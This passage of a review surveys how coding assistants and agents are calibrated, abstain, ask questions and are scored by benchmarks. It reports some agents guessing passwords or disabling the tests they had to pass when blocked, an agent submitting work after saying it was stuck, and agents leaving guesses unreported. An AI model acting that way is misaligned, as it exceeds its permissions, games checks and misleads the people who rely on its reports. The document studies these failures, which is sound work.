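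Recalibration can therefore help a team that computes its threshold from costs, but in code editors even the recalibrated scores may be of little use. Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, examined 24.8 million suggestions that a completion model showed to programmers working in Java, Python or Kotlin. They used the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the model's confidence and compared it with whether the programmer accepted the suggestion. Recalibration cut the ECE from 0.301 to 0.092. But the Brier skill score rose only from −0.558 to −0.015, so the recalibrated scores were still no better than predicting the average acceptance rate of 26% for every suggestion.

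Recalibrating the token probabilities separately for each programmer raised the skill score to 0.020, barely above zero. These results measure how well the probabilities predict acceptance. The probabilities could predict correctness better, because programmers reject correct suggestions they don't need and accept wrong ones that look right. But a designer who uses token probabilities to decide which suggestions to show shouldn't expect recalibration to make those probabilities informative.

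### Results for whole programs

Bouchard and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons on newly written code, testing a dozen scores on 1,711 problems (1,055 in Python, 386 in Java and 270 in SQL). Five models from OpenAI and Google wrote the code, which the researchers checked with tests or against a reference answer. The table shows some of the Python results. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 56%.

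| Score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ECE | GPT-4o, AUROC | GPT-4o, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Functional entropy | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average token probability was the best calibrated of these five scores but the worst at ranking answers, only slightly better than chance. The lowest token probability was very poorly calibrated but ranked answers fairly well. A team that picked its score by ECE alone would choose the average token probability, which is nearly useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

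That low ECE also seems to be partly a coincidence. The average token probability tends to be high whatever the task, which looks like good calibration when the model gets 91% of the problems right. On the SQL problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 45% right and the same score had an ECE of 0.52, so the score must have stayed far above the share of correct answers.

This may be why studies disagree about which scores to trust. Bouchard and colleagues report that an earlier paper by Spiess and colleagues, *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, found token probabilities better calibrated than stated confidence. In Bouchard and colleagues' own Python tests, that was true for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o but not for GPT-4o-mini. A team would have to check which scores to trust for its own model and kind of task.

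Checking whether programs behaved the same way gave the most dependable ranking. Functional entropy and two closely related scores had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. Older methods, which use a model trained to compare the meaning of ordinary sentences, mostly did no better than chance. They put nearly all the programs in one group, whether or not the programs did the same thing.

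For Java, no method had an AUROC above 0.71 with any model, so even the best would rank a wrong program above a correct one in about three of ten comparisons. For SQL, the AUROC of functional entropy ranged from 0.67 to 0.84.

Measuring agreement also takes more computation. Bouchard and colleagues generated ten extra programs per problem, though five gave almost the same ranking in most settings. An inline completion tool can hardly write five extra versions every time a programmer pauses, but an agent about to change payment code can. The researchers recommend running the code when good tests and a safe place to run it are available, and using functional entropy otherwise.

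### Working code and secure code

A model may be more overconfident about one property of its code than about another. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write 36,000 programs for 100 security-sensitive Python tasks. Each model then estimated the probability that its program worked and, separately, the probability that it was secure. Tests checked the programs for both properties. In a further experiment, the models tried to fix known vulnerabilities in real projects.

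| Model | ECE for working code | ECE for secure code | ECE for secure fixes in real projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.55–0.59 | 0.40–0.43 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42–0.44 | 0.16–0.17 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.77–0.78 | 0.24–0.25 | 0.73 |

Every model was worse calibrated about whether its code worked than about whether it was secure. Siddiq and colleagues suggest this is because whether code works depends on complicated behaviour when it runs. Differences in how cautious the models' stated confidence was could also explain the gap. If most of the code fails, stating lower confidence lowers a model's expected calibration error (ECE), even if its confidence doesn't separate the programs that fail from those that pass.

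The result for real projects is more worrying. Of all GPT-4o-mini's fixes, 83% were both insecure and given a confidence of at least 80% by the model, compared with 70% and 74% for the other two models. An abstention threshold of 80% would have held back few of the bad fixes. Working in a large project may not be the only cause, since these tasks also involved three more programming languages and asked for a patch instead of a new function. But a coding agent's work is much more like these tasks than like writing a single Python function.

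One method in the study appears almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE near zero. However, its confidence score is the share of 20 programs for the same task that passed the tests, so it is calculated from the results it is supposed to predict. An assistant that already had those results would not need a confidence score.

### Marking doubtful lines

An assistant can use a confidence score for the whole program to decide whether to ask a question or refuse, but it needs a score for each line to decide where to leave a gap. Gros and Devanbu collected Python programs written by GPT-4o and a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and ran tests on them. When a program failed, two stronger models looked for the smallest change that would make it pass. Gros and Devanbu counted the lines changed by this repair as wrong and the rest as right.

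After recalibration, the Brier skill scores for GPT-4o's lines were as follows:

| Source of the score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.03 |
| Agreement among several programs | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence for each line | 0.17 |
| Probe on a small second model | 0.19 |

The low figure for token probabilities fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that highlighting low-probability tokens didn't help programmers. The recalibrated token probabilities had an ECE of just 0.01, but they were all nearly the same, as with the assistant that gives every guess 60%.

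The small model behind the probe has about half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so running it alongside a model like GPT-4o takes little extra computation. But the probe worked well only on problems like those in its training data. When Gros and Devanbu trained it on short programming exercises and tested it on functions from popular GitHub projects, its skill score fell to 0.08. The shop's checkout page is more like the GitHub functions than the exercises.

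The overall figures may also somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Gros and Devanbu left out failed programs that had no known repair. For GPT-4o, this removed about 400 of the 1,055 problems in one of the four collections. The whole approach may well be wrong in those programs, which would make marking a few doubtful lines least useful there.

### The risk-coverage curve

A team that doesn't trust the confidence scores as probabilities can still use them to rank answers. It can plot selective risk against coverage, with coverage on the horizontal axis. At the far right of the curve, the assistant answers everything, so selective risk equals its overall error rate. Raising the threshold drops the least confident answers first, which moves the assistant left along the curve.

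If the scores contain no information, the curve is flat, because the assistant drops correct and wrong answers in equal proportion. If the ranking is perfect, the curve slopes down and reaches zero once the assistant has dropped all its wrong answers. Real curves lie in between. A curve can turn upwards at the far left if some of the most confident answers are wrong.

In *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, Jeong, Kim and Park (2026) measured how GPT-4o's error rate changed as it answered fewer problems from APPS, a collection of Python problems. When it answered every problem, 43% of its answers were wrong. The error rate fell to 29% when it answered about half and 22% when it answered a third. If its confidence scores had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could have answered 57% of the problems without an error. The default score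 was the average token probability, so it is not surprising that the error rate fell slowly.

This assistant would not be safe for the payment code even if it refused two-thirds of the requests. At an error rate of 22% and an L of 47, each answer loses about 2.5 minutes on average. Answers would break even at an L of about 35.

### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A team could read a threshold off its own risk-coverage curve, but a curve drawn from a few hundred examples is partly luck. Jeong and colleagues add a safety margin for this. Their method, which they call selective code generation, works as follows:

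1. Collect problems that already have a correct solution. A fuzzing tool, which feeds a program a large number of varied inputs, runs each solution and records its outputs. Every input and its output become a test, with at least 600 for each problem.
2. Have the model write a program for each problem, and run it on some of these tests. A program counts as correct if the results show, with high confidence, that it would pass at least 65% of all such tests. If the answer isn't clear yet, run more tests, up to 150.
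3. Give each program a confidence score. By default, this is the average token probability.
4. For a possible threshold, count the errors among the programs that score above it. Calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be, and add 5 percentage points in case the tests have misjudged some programs.
5. Search for the lowest threshold at which this pessimistic figure is within the target, which is 30% by default. From then on, return "I don't know" for any new program that scores below it.

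Suppose 100 of the programs score above a threshold and 20 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 20%, but the true rate could be higher. The upper limit at 90% confidence is about 26%, and adding 5 points gives 31%. This threshold fails a 30% target, so the method would choose a stricter one. (The real margin is a little wider still, because the method corrects for having tried several thresholds.)

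At least nine times out of ten, a threshold chosen this way will keep the error rate among the answers the assistant gives within the target. The method doesn't require calibrated scores, or even good ones. But if the scores rank answers badly, it can meet the target only by having the assistant decline most requests, and sometimes it can't meet it at all. With CodeLlama, an older open model, it found no threshold that met the 30% target.

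Jeong and colleagues repeated the experiment 50 times, each time randomly splitting the problems into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it. GPT-4o's error rate on APPS fell from 43% to 22%, below the 30% target, but it answered only 34% of the problems. The method was also very cautious when it had little data. GPT-4o's error rate on HumanEval's 164 problems was only 21%, so it could have answered all of them and stayed within the target. With the chosen thresholds, it answered 16% on average, probably because such a small sample requires a wide margin for chance.

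A better score helps a great deal. In another experiment, half of the score was based on how many tests the program passed from a separate set. The error rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, then fell from 49% to about 15% on a set of simple Python problems, while the model still answered 58% of them. However, those tests were made by running a correct solution, and a developer who already had one would not need the assistant to write it.

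The 65% rule made little difference in these experiments. On APPS, the error rate among GPT-4o's answers was 22.7% by the usual measure, which counts partly correct programs as wrong. But under the 65% rule, a payment function that handles euros properly and gets yen wrong could count as correct if only a quarter of the tests used yen. For code that charges customers, a team should still require a program to pass nearly every test.

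### Refusing a whole task

Zhou and colleagues also use problems with known tests to choose a threshold and offer a guarantee, but their assistant decides whether to attempt a task at all. It writes 64 programs, groups them by their outputs, and refuses the task if no group is large enough.

Tests written by a model can spoil this comparison. For example, a model may test a Fibonacci program with a negative input, which the task never defined. One correct program stops with an error, another returns zero and a third never finishes, so they appear to disagree. The method therefore discards tests on which many programs crash or the outputs vary widely.

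This made refusals much more accurate. With DeepSeek-Coder, an open model, 72% of the refused HumanEval tasks were ones the model was likely to fail, compared with 49% for the best existing method tested. The ranking was also better. On a set of simple Python problems, meeting a 20% risk limit meant refusing 30% of the tasks with the agreement score, but more than 80% with a score based on token probabilities.

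The 20% limit here differs from the one in selective code generation because it applies to the chance, for each task, that three programs in a row are all wrong. If each program has a 58% chance of being wrong, all three will be wrong about 20% of the time, so a task can be within the limit even though a single program would usually fail. A developer who receives only one program can therefore face a risk well above 20%.

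The limit also applies to an average over all tasks, in which a refused task counts as zero risk. Zhou and colleagues describe it as a guarantee about the tasks that the assistant accepts, but their formula allows a higher risk on those tasks. If the assistant refuses 30% of tasks, the average risk on the rest can be as high as 29%. If it refuses 80%, it could fail every task it accepts and still meet the limit. The bound used by Jeong and colleagues avoids this problem because it divides the errors by the number of answers given. It is clearly the better guarantee for a team that wants to know how often an answer is wrong.

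### A guarantee for the average task

Both guarantees assume that new tasks resemble the ones used to choose the threshold. Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, by choosing thresholds on one set of Python problems and applying them to another. The share of refusals that were justified stayed about the same for three of the four models, but fell from 73% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder. Both sets contain short, self-contained exercises, and they resemble each other far more than either resembles a shop's code.

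Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate. An assistant that is wrong 10% of the time overall could be wrong 5% of the time on text formatting and 55% of the time on payments, if one task in ten involves payments. The assumption is even less likely to hold for coding agents, because their tasks aren't independent. Cuadron and Gupta's agents failed more often when they built on code that contained their own earlier mistakes, so an error rate measured on fresh problems would underestimate the error rate in the later steps of a long job.

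The tests can also miss the error. Fuzzing records whatever the existing solution does, so if that solution passes euros to a function that takes cents, a new program that does the same will count as correct. Agreement has a similar weakness, since 64 programs that all assume euros form one large group, which wrongly suggests that they are correct. In both cases, the measured error rate and the bound are too low.

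Finally, a single error rate gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 5 of them wrong, and each correct answer saves 10 minutes, for a total of 950 minutes. In the internal tool, where each mistake loses 20 minutes, the errors lose 100 minutes, and the assistant is well worth having. In payment code, where L is 317 minutes, they lose 1,585 minutes, and the team would have been better off without it. Separate thresholds for the two kinds of code would solve this, but each needs its own set of past tasks with known answers. A small shop may have hundreds of these for routine code and only a handful for payments.

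## Controlled tests of agents that may decline, act or ask

An agent can change code even when it has good evidence that it shouldn't. Confidence scores don't reveal this, so some researchers set up tasks where the agent should leave the code alone, hand the work back or ask a question, and record what it does.

### Bugs that somebody has already fixed

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* tests agents on FixedBench, which adapts 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. SWE-bench normally gives an agent the code from before the developers fixed the bug, but FixedBench gives it the same report with the fix already in the code. The agent succeeds if it changes no executable code, though it may add tests, comments or documentation.

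All five models tested made unnecessary edits in 35% to 65% of cases, even though the project's history showed the fix and the tests were ready to run. Some of these edits were probably harmless. Of the runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 made unnecessary edits, 87% included a change unrelated to the reported bug, and 47% included one that did not affect the program's behavior (a run could include both).

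The researchers also gave two of the models different instructions. The table shows how often each one correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report and nothing else | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or report that it is gone and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

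Telling the agent to reproduce the bug did not help unless the instruction also said that it could stop. When told to "reproduce, then fix", Sonnet recognised that the bug was gone in 79.5% of runs, almost the same as the 81.0% when it had the option to stop, but it edited the code far more often. The researchers suspect that this is because training mostly rewards patches. The recognition figures are approximate because another model classified the runs, and a human disagreed with about a fifth of its labels in a sample.

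More reasoning made no significant difference. GPT-5.4 mini abstained correctly on 61.5% of tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at its highest, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Evidence mattered more, as removing the project history and the ready-made test environment lowered Sonnet's rate with the bug report alone from 65.0% to 50.0%. Even without them, offering the option to stop raised the rate to 72.9%.

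Solve rates on ordinary, unfixed bugs also did not fall when the models could abstain. Sonnet solved 72.0% of these bugs with the report alone and 72.5% with the option to abstain, and GPT-5.4 mini's rate rose from 60.8% to 65.5%.

### Bugs that are only partly fixed

Offering abstention made results worse when an earlier fix was wrong or incomplete. For 150 tasks, the researchers applied a faulty patch from GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, so the code still needed work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the option to abstain, these figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

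Both models left the code alone at least as often when it was still broken as when it was fixed. The two sets of tasks differ, and the partly fixed bugs may be harder, but nothing in these results suggests that either model could tell a complete fix from an incomplete one. The instruction seems to have raised the models' threshold for editing without making them better at judging which code needed it.

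Whether the instruction is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the researchers did not estimate. With Sonnet, it prevented 15.5 unnecessary edits per 100 reports of bugs that were already fixed, but caused 10.6 more wrong abstentions per 100 reports of partly fixed bugs. If both kinds of report are equally common, the instruction is worth using unless a wrong abstention does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as an unnecessary edit. If reports of fixed bugs are ten times as common, that limit rises to about 15 times.

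Most of the extra abstentions may also have done little harm, because the edits they replaced rarely worked. Sonnet repaired 8.7% of the partly fixed bugs without the instruction and 6.0% with it, a difference within the margin of error. Both a failed patch and a wrong abstention can mislead a developer into closing the report.

### Newer models and other reasons to stop

All five models in FixedBench now have successors, and nobody seems to have published FixedBench results for those. But researchers have run related tests on some newer models. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models repair tasks with a built-in obstacle, such as source files the agent had no permission to change. They marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know it needed outside help. On average, this came after seven or eight of the 80 steps allowed.

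When the obstacle was permanent, 98.6% of runs reached that point, yet a third of all runs continued until they used up their steps. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Giving agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, reduced the share of runs that used every step from 34.0% to 6.7%. As in FixedBench, the agents usually had the evidence already, and they were much more likely to act on it when they had an accepted way to stop.

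Chen and colleagues also count stopping too early as a failure. Some of the faults in their tests disappear if the agent tries again, so an agent that hands over at the first error fails those tasks. The tool caused a few of these premature handovers, and it barely changed the behaviour of Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested a different false premise, in which a user insists that correct work is wrong. In one set of patch reviews, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave up a correct judgement in 28% of cases, compared with 9% for the newer Gemini 4.0 Argon. When the agent had to write down its claims, evidence and confidence before reading the complaint, the rate fell to zero for both models. Writing the same record after reading the complaint helped very little.

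Agents seem better at limiting a change once one is needed. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) compares successful patches by 18 models with the developers' own. After adjusting for differences between tasks, the share of edits that were necessary was higher for ten models than for the developers and lower for three, all versions of Gemini Flash. But agents are slower to stop. In *Termination Lag* (2026), between a third and more than half of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct patch. Some of those steps may be useful, since an agent has to check whether its patch is correct.

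### Google's two filters

A team can also give the decision to a separate model. Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Abstain and Validate*, added one filter before Google's repair agent and another after it. They tested both on 174 human-reported bugs in Google's code, each with a hidden test for checking repairs. The agent tried to fix each bug 20 times, and 11% of attempts succeeded.

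The first filter determines whether the agent attempts the bug. Gemini 2.0 Flash is given the bug report and guidelines, such as checking whether the report identifies the faulty code, and predicts "success" or "failure". If the model assigns "success" a probability below 0.5, the agent skips the bug.

The second filter decides whether a developer should see a patch. It first rejects patches that fail the relevant existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes a description of what a correct fix should do and judges the patch against it. Each approved patch gets a score based on the average token probability of the verdict, so a team can show every approved patch or only those with the highest scores.

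The last column of the table applies the earlier rule for when to guess rather than stay silent. It shows how large the loss from a wrong patch can be, as a multiple of the gain from a correct one, before showing patches becomes worse than staying silent.

| Setting | Bugs left | Bugs dropped | Success rate of one attempt | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 174 | 0 | 11% | 0.13 × gain |
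| First filter only | 39 | 135 | 21% | 0.27 × gain |
| Both, all approved patches | 33 | 141 | 29% | 0.41 × gain |
| Both, top quarter of scores | 25 | 149 | 35% | 0.54 × gain |
| Both, top tenth of scores | 12 | 162 | 53% | 1.13 × gain |

The second filter on its own also reached 29%, at its strictest setting.

The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in 20 attempts, but the published percentages imply that the first filter dropped about 30 of these. The second filter also rejects good patches. A patch that passes the hidden test has a 54% chance of reaching a developer if the team shows every approved patch, but a 16% chance if it shows only the top tenth.

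The first filter favours detailed reports. Those it accepted averaged 1,239 characters, compared with 772 for those it rejected. This is reasonable if the agent needs the detail, but the agent may never try to fix a serious bug that has a short description.

Both filters use the bug report, so it is a little surprising that they work better together. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that seeing a patch makes a model more likely to accept it. In one case, a report asked for a change to how amounts appeared in a particular situation, but the agent removed the decimal point everywhere. The model's description of a correct fix didn't limit the change to that situation either, so the filter approved the patch.

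Cambronero and colleagues chose the 0.5 threshold on a separate set of bugs because it gave a good balance between finding fixable bugs and avoiding hopeless ones. They leave the effort of reviewing patches and the value of fixing bugs to future work, though both could change which setting is best. Suppose the agent produces one patch for each remaining bug, and a correct patch saves an hour. If a wrong patch wastes 6 minutes, showing the top quarter saves about 430 minutes in total and showing the top tenth saves about 350. If a wrong patch wastes 30 minutes, the totals are about 40 and 210, so the stricter setting is better.

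Neither setting would be good enough for the payment code, where even the lower estimate of the loss is 4.7 times the gain. But both Gemini models are now old, and a current repair agent would probably start well above 11%.

### How often agents ask

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to remove most of the detail from 500 SWE-bench Verified reports. GPT-4o also played the user, answering questions from the full report. The researchers gave agents either the short or the full version and varied how strongly they encouraged questions. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of short reports on which the agent failed to ask, and the second is the share of full reports on which it asked needlessly.

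| Model | Told it may ask | Told to check that everything is clear | Told that asking is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

Encouraging Sonnet 3.5 to ask questions cut the rate at which it failed to ask when it should have from 81% to about 10%, but raised its rate of needless questions from zero to between 24% and 36%. Llama asked about nearly everything once encouraged, and Qwen never asked. Only Sonnet 4 improved on both measures, and only with the strongest wording. A team can't assume that an instruction tuned for one model will work for another. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that first asked later would count as not asking.

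These models are all out of date. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested later ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also have successors now. It used 300 tasks, half changes to software projects and half database queries, and each had three to five details that were deliberately made missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agent often discovers these problems only after it has started work.

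On the software tasks, the agents' questions covered 24% to 36% of the gaps in the information they were given, and 26% to 57% of the questions were relevant to a gap. With full information, the agents solved 67% to 85% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 1% to 9% when they had to ask for what was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

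The drop makes the agents' questioning look worse than it was, because an agent must fill every gap to pass. If an agent has a 36% chance of asking about each of four gaps, independently, it will ask about all four less than 2% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also chose details that an agent could hardly guess, and kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking, whereas in ordinary work some silent guesses are right.

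### Whether they ask the right questions

In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 short programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per problem, though about 1.65 were needed. Letting it reason at length lowered the average to 0.24. When two details were missing, even the best model asked about both in only 8% of problems.

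Three of the five models tested without extended reasoning asked about a missing unit two-thirds of the time, while none asked about a missing comparison rule, such as how to break a tie, more than 12.5% of the time. The result for units is mildly encouraging for the choice between euros and cents. But in these problems the information was missing from a short text the model had just read, whereas the shop's assistant would have to notice that a function in another file doesn't specify the unit.

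The main score in *ClarifyCodeBench* rewards a model for asking the right questions early. A question about a deleted detail earns 1 point in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The total is divided by the highest total possible for the number of questions asked, with that number capped at the number of missing details. A model that asks about one of two missing details in the first turn and then stops therefore gets a perfect score, although it still has to guess the other. A second score, based on the number of rounds, penalises stopping too soon.

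The same group reran the test on newer models in *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026). With a simple prompt, GPT-5.5 asked about 15% of the missing details, Grok 4.5 asked about 16% and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 32%. Of GPT-5.5's questions, 59% were about a missing detail, so it chose them fairly well but asked too few.

CONTRA is a method for choosing questions. A model lists possible questions and writes two plausible answers to each. It then writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. The method drops a question if its two answers lead to the same outputs, on the principle that an answer is useful only if it can change what the assistant does. It also drops irrelevant questions and those that the request already answers. With CONTRA, GPT-5.5 asked about 37% of the missing details and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 44%.

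Fang and colleagues also built a version that runs after the agent has finished and lists decisions the developer may want to confirm. On 40 small tasks in real Python projects, it found 262 decisions, of which 116 were missing from the agent's own report. The agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, so even a recent agent leaves many guesses unreported. The list doesn't interrupt the developer before the work starts, but it is useful only if somebody reads it before other code depends on the guesses.

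### How much the answers help

Better questions improved results only slightly in *CONTRA*. GPT-5.5 asked about more than twice as many missing details, but the share of its programs that passed the tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. When it didn't ask, it may often have guessed correctly, so the answers would have added nothing new. The problems come from a public collection, so GPT-5.5 may also have seen the original versions in training.

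The gains were far larger when an agent couldn't guess what the work required. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 100 tasks from freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. It told the agent to clarify the job with a simulated client, then write the software without further contact. The table shows how often the result passed every test.

| Model | No questions | After asking questions | Full requirements from the start |
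|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The missing details included how to start the program and what form its inputs and outputs should take, so one wrong guess could make the whole task fail. Among the newer models that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of tasks after asking questions, Claude Opus 5 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. These results don't show whether the models would have asked without being told to. An answer also doesn't help if the agent misunderstands it, and across the nine models tested, agents gave wrong answers on 3% to 6% of the hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

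Agents can ask fewer questions if they check the code first. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when given the full report. It got almost as much information as Qwen 3 Coder with roughly four questions per task instead of six, because it searched the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Qwen often asked the user for information that was already in the code.

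### What the tests count as a mistake

The tests define a correct abstention differently, so a good result on one says little about how an agent would do on another.

| Test | The agent is right to | It abstains too much if it |
|---|---|---|
| *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* | leave fixed code alone | leaves partly fixed code alone |
| *Abstain and Validate* | withhold repairs that would fail | withholds repairs that would work |
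| *Knowing When to Stop* | hand over once it needs outside help | hands over before trying reasonable remedies |
| *Ambig-SWE* | ask about a shortened report | asks about a full report |
| *HiL-Bench* | ask about a planted gap | asks irrelevant questions |
| *ClarifyCodeBench* | ask about a deleted detail | asks for too many rounds |

None of these tests accounts for the harm a failure causes later. Each run ends when the agent submits its work or runs out of steps, before anyone can build on a bad edit or a wrong guess and before the error can affect customers. FixedBench counts an edit that changes nothing and an edit that breaks refunds as the same mistake. In the tests of questions, the simulated users answer at once, don't get tired and are usually right, so the results understate the burden of asking. Bui comes closest to including later harm, with a formula that has separate terms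 for breaking correct work and for leaving a defect in place, but the formula doesn't specify how large either harm is.

A single score must still weigh missed gaps against needless questions. Trinh and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the share of gaps the agent asks about and the share of its questions that are relevant. *ClarEval* also penalises redundant questions. Such scores apply the same weights whether the missing detail is a button label or the unit of a payment.

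This can make the wrong agent look better. On the software tasks in *HiL-Bench*, GPT-5.4 scored 35.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 29.9%, because most of Claude's questions were irrelevant. But Claude asked about 34.6% of the gaps, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.4. If each relevant question covered a different gap, Claude asked roughly 80 more questions per 100 gaps and covered about eight more gaps, which is around ten extra questions per extra gap. At 3 minutes a question, each extra gap takes about 30 minutes of the developer's time.

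Suppose a silent guess would have been right half the time. At the lower loss in the payment example, 47 minutes, covering a gap saves 28 minutes on average, so the extra questions are not quite worth asking. At the higher loss, 317 minutes, covering a gap saves 163 minutes on average, and Claude is clearly the better choice despite its lower score.

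## Training rewards and deployed assistants: thresholds in use

Most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including declining or asking a question. Companies that train coding assistants on user feedback choose their own rewards. Both the test scores and these rewards imply a threshold for declining to guess, even if nobody has calculated it.

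### Tests that make guessing free

Students who are unsure of an exam answer usually write something, because a blank can't earn a point. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that language models guess for the same reason. If a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", L is zero and so is the threshold. A model with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Developers use such scores to compare and tune models, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

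*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, examined ten influential benchmarks. Only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even there "I don't know" could score lower than an answer with factual errors. SWE-bench, the source of the bug reports in several of the agent tests, gives a wrong patch and an admission of uncertainty the same score.

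Results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how scoring rules affect rankings. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini higher. If each correct answer earned a point and each error deducted one, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56.

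Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. In the version they tested, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns t. A guess with probability p of being correct earns p on average, so the model should guess when p is above t. This creates the same incentive as the error penalty in the earlier version, so a model that gets 75% credit for abstaining should behave like one that loses 3 points for each mistake. When told that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini guessed nearly every time and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini, so its earlier low score came partly from abstaining without being instructed to.

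### What models do when they know the penalty

Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models from 2025, with and without the scoring rule. They also tried a consistency check, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. The table shows the average score per question when an error loses as many points as a correct answer earns.

| Model | Neither | Rule stated | Consistency check | Both |
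|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and the models nearly always abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still didn't abstain enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, which imply thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering. The payment code's lower threshold of 82% falls between those two thresholds.

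When errors carried no penalty and the question didn't include the scoring rule, the consistency check lowered every model's score because it replaced some correct answers with abstentions. When the question included the rule, a check raised every score slightly, but Kalai and colleagues had changed it to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. The comparison shows that a check can be adapted to the scoring rule, but it doesn't show that the same check helps in both cases.

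*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested which of the stated payoffs a model responds to. The prompt asks for a confidence score, announces the payoffs and adds five short principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 70% confidence. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 97% with a plain question to 56% with the full prompt, and its selective risk fell from 53% to 36%. That is still above the 30% maximum expected if every answer had at least a 70% chance of being right.

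Zong and colleagues then multiplied each payoff by 100, one at a time. The first row below seems to come from a version of the prompt without the principles, so its error rate is higher than 36%. The last column shows how often the model answered rather than abstained on questions it could answer correctly.

| Points for correct / wrong / abstaining | Confidence above which answering pays | Error rate among answers | Correct answers kept |
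|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 42% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 45% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 43% | 91% |
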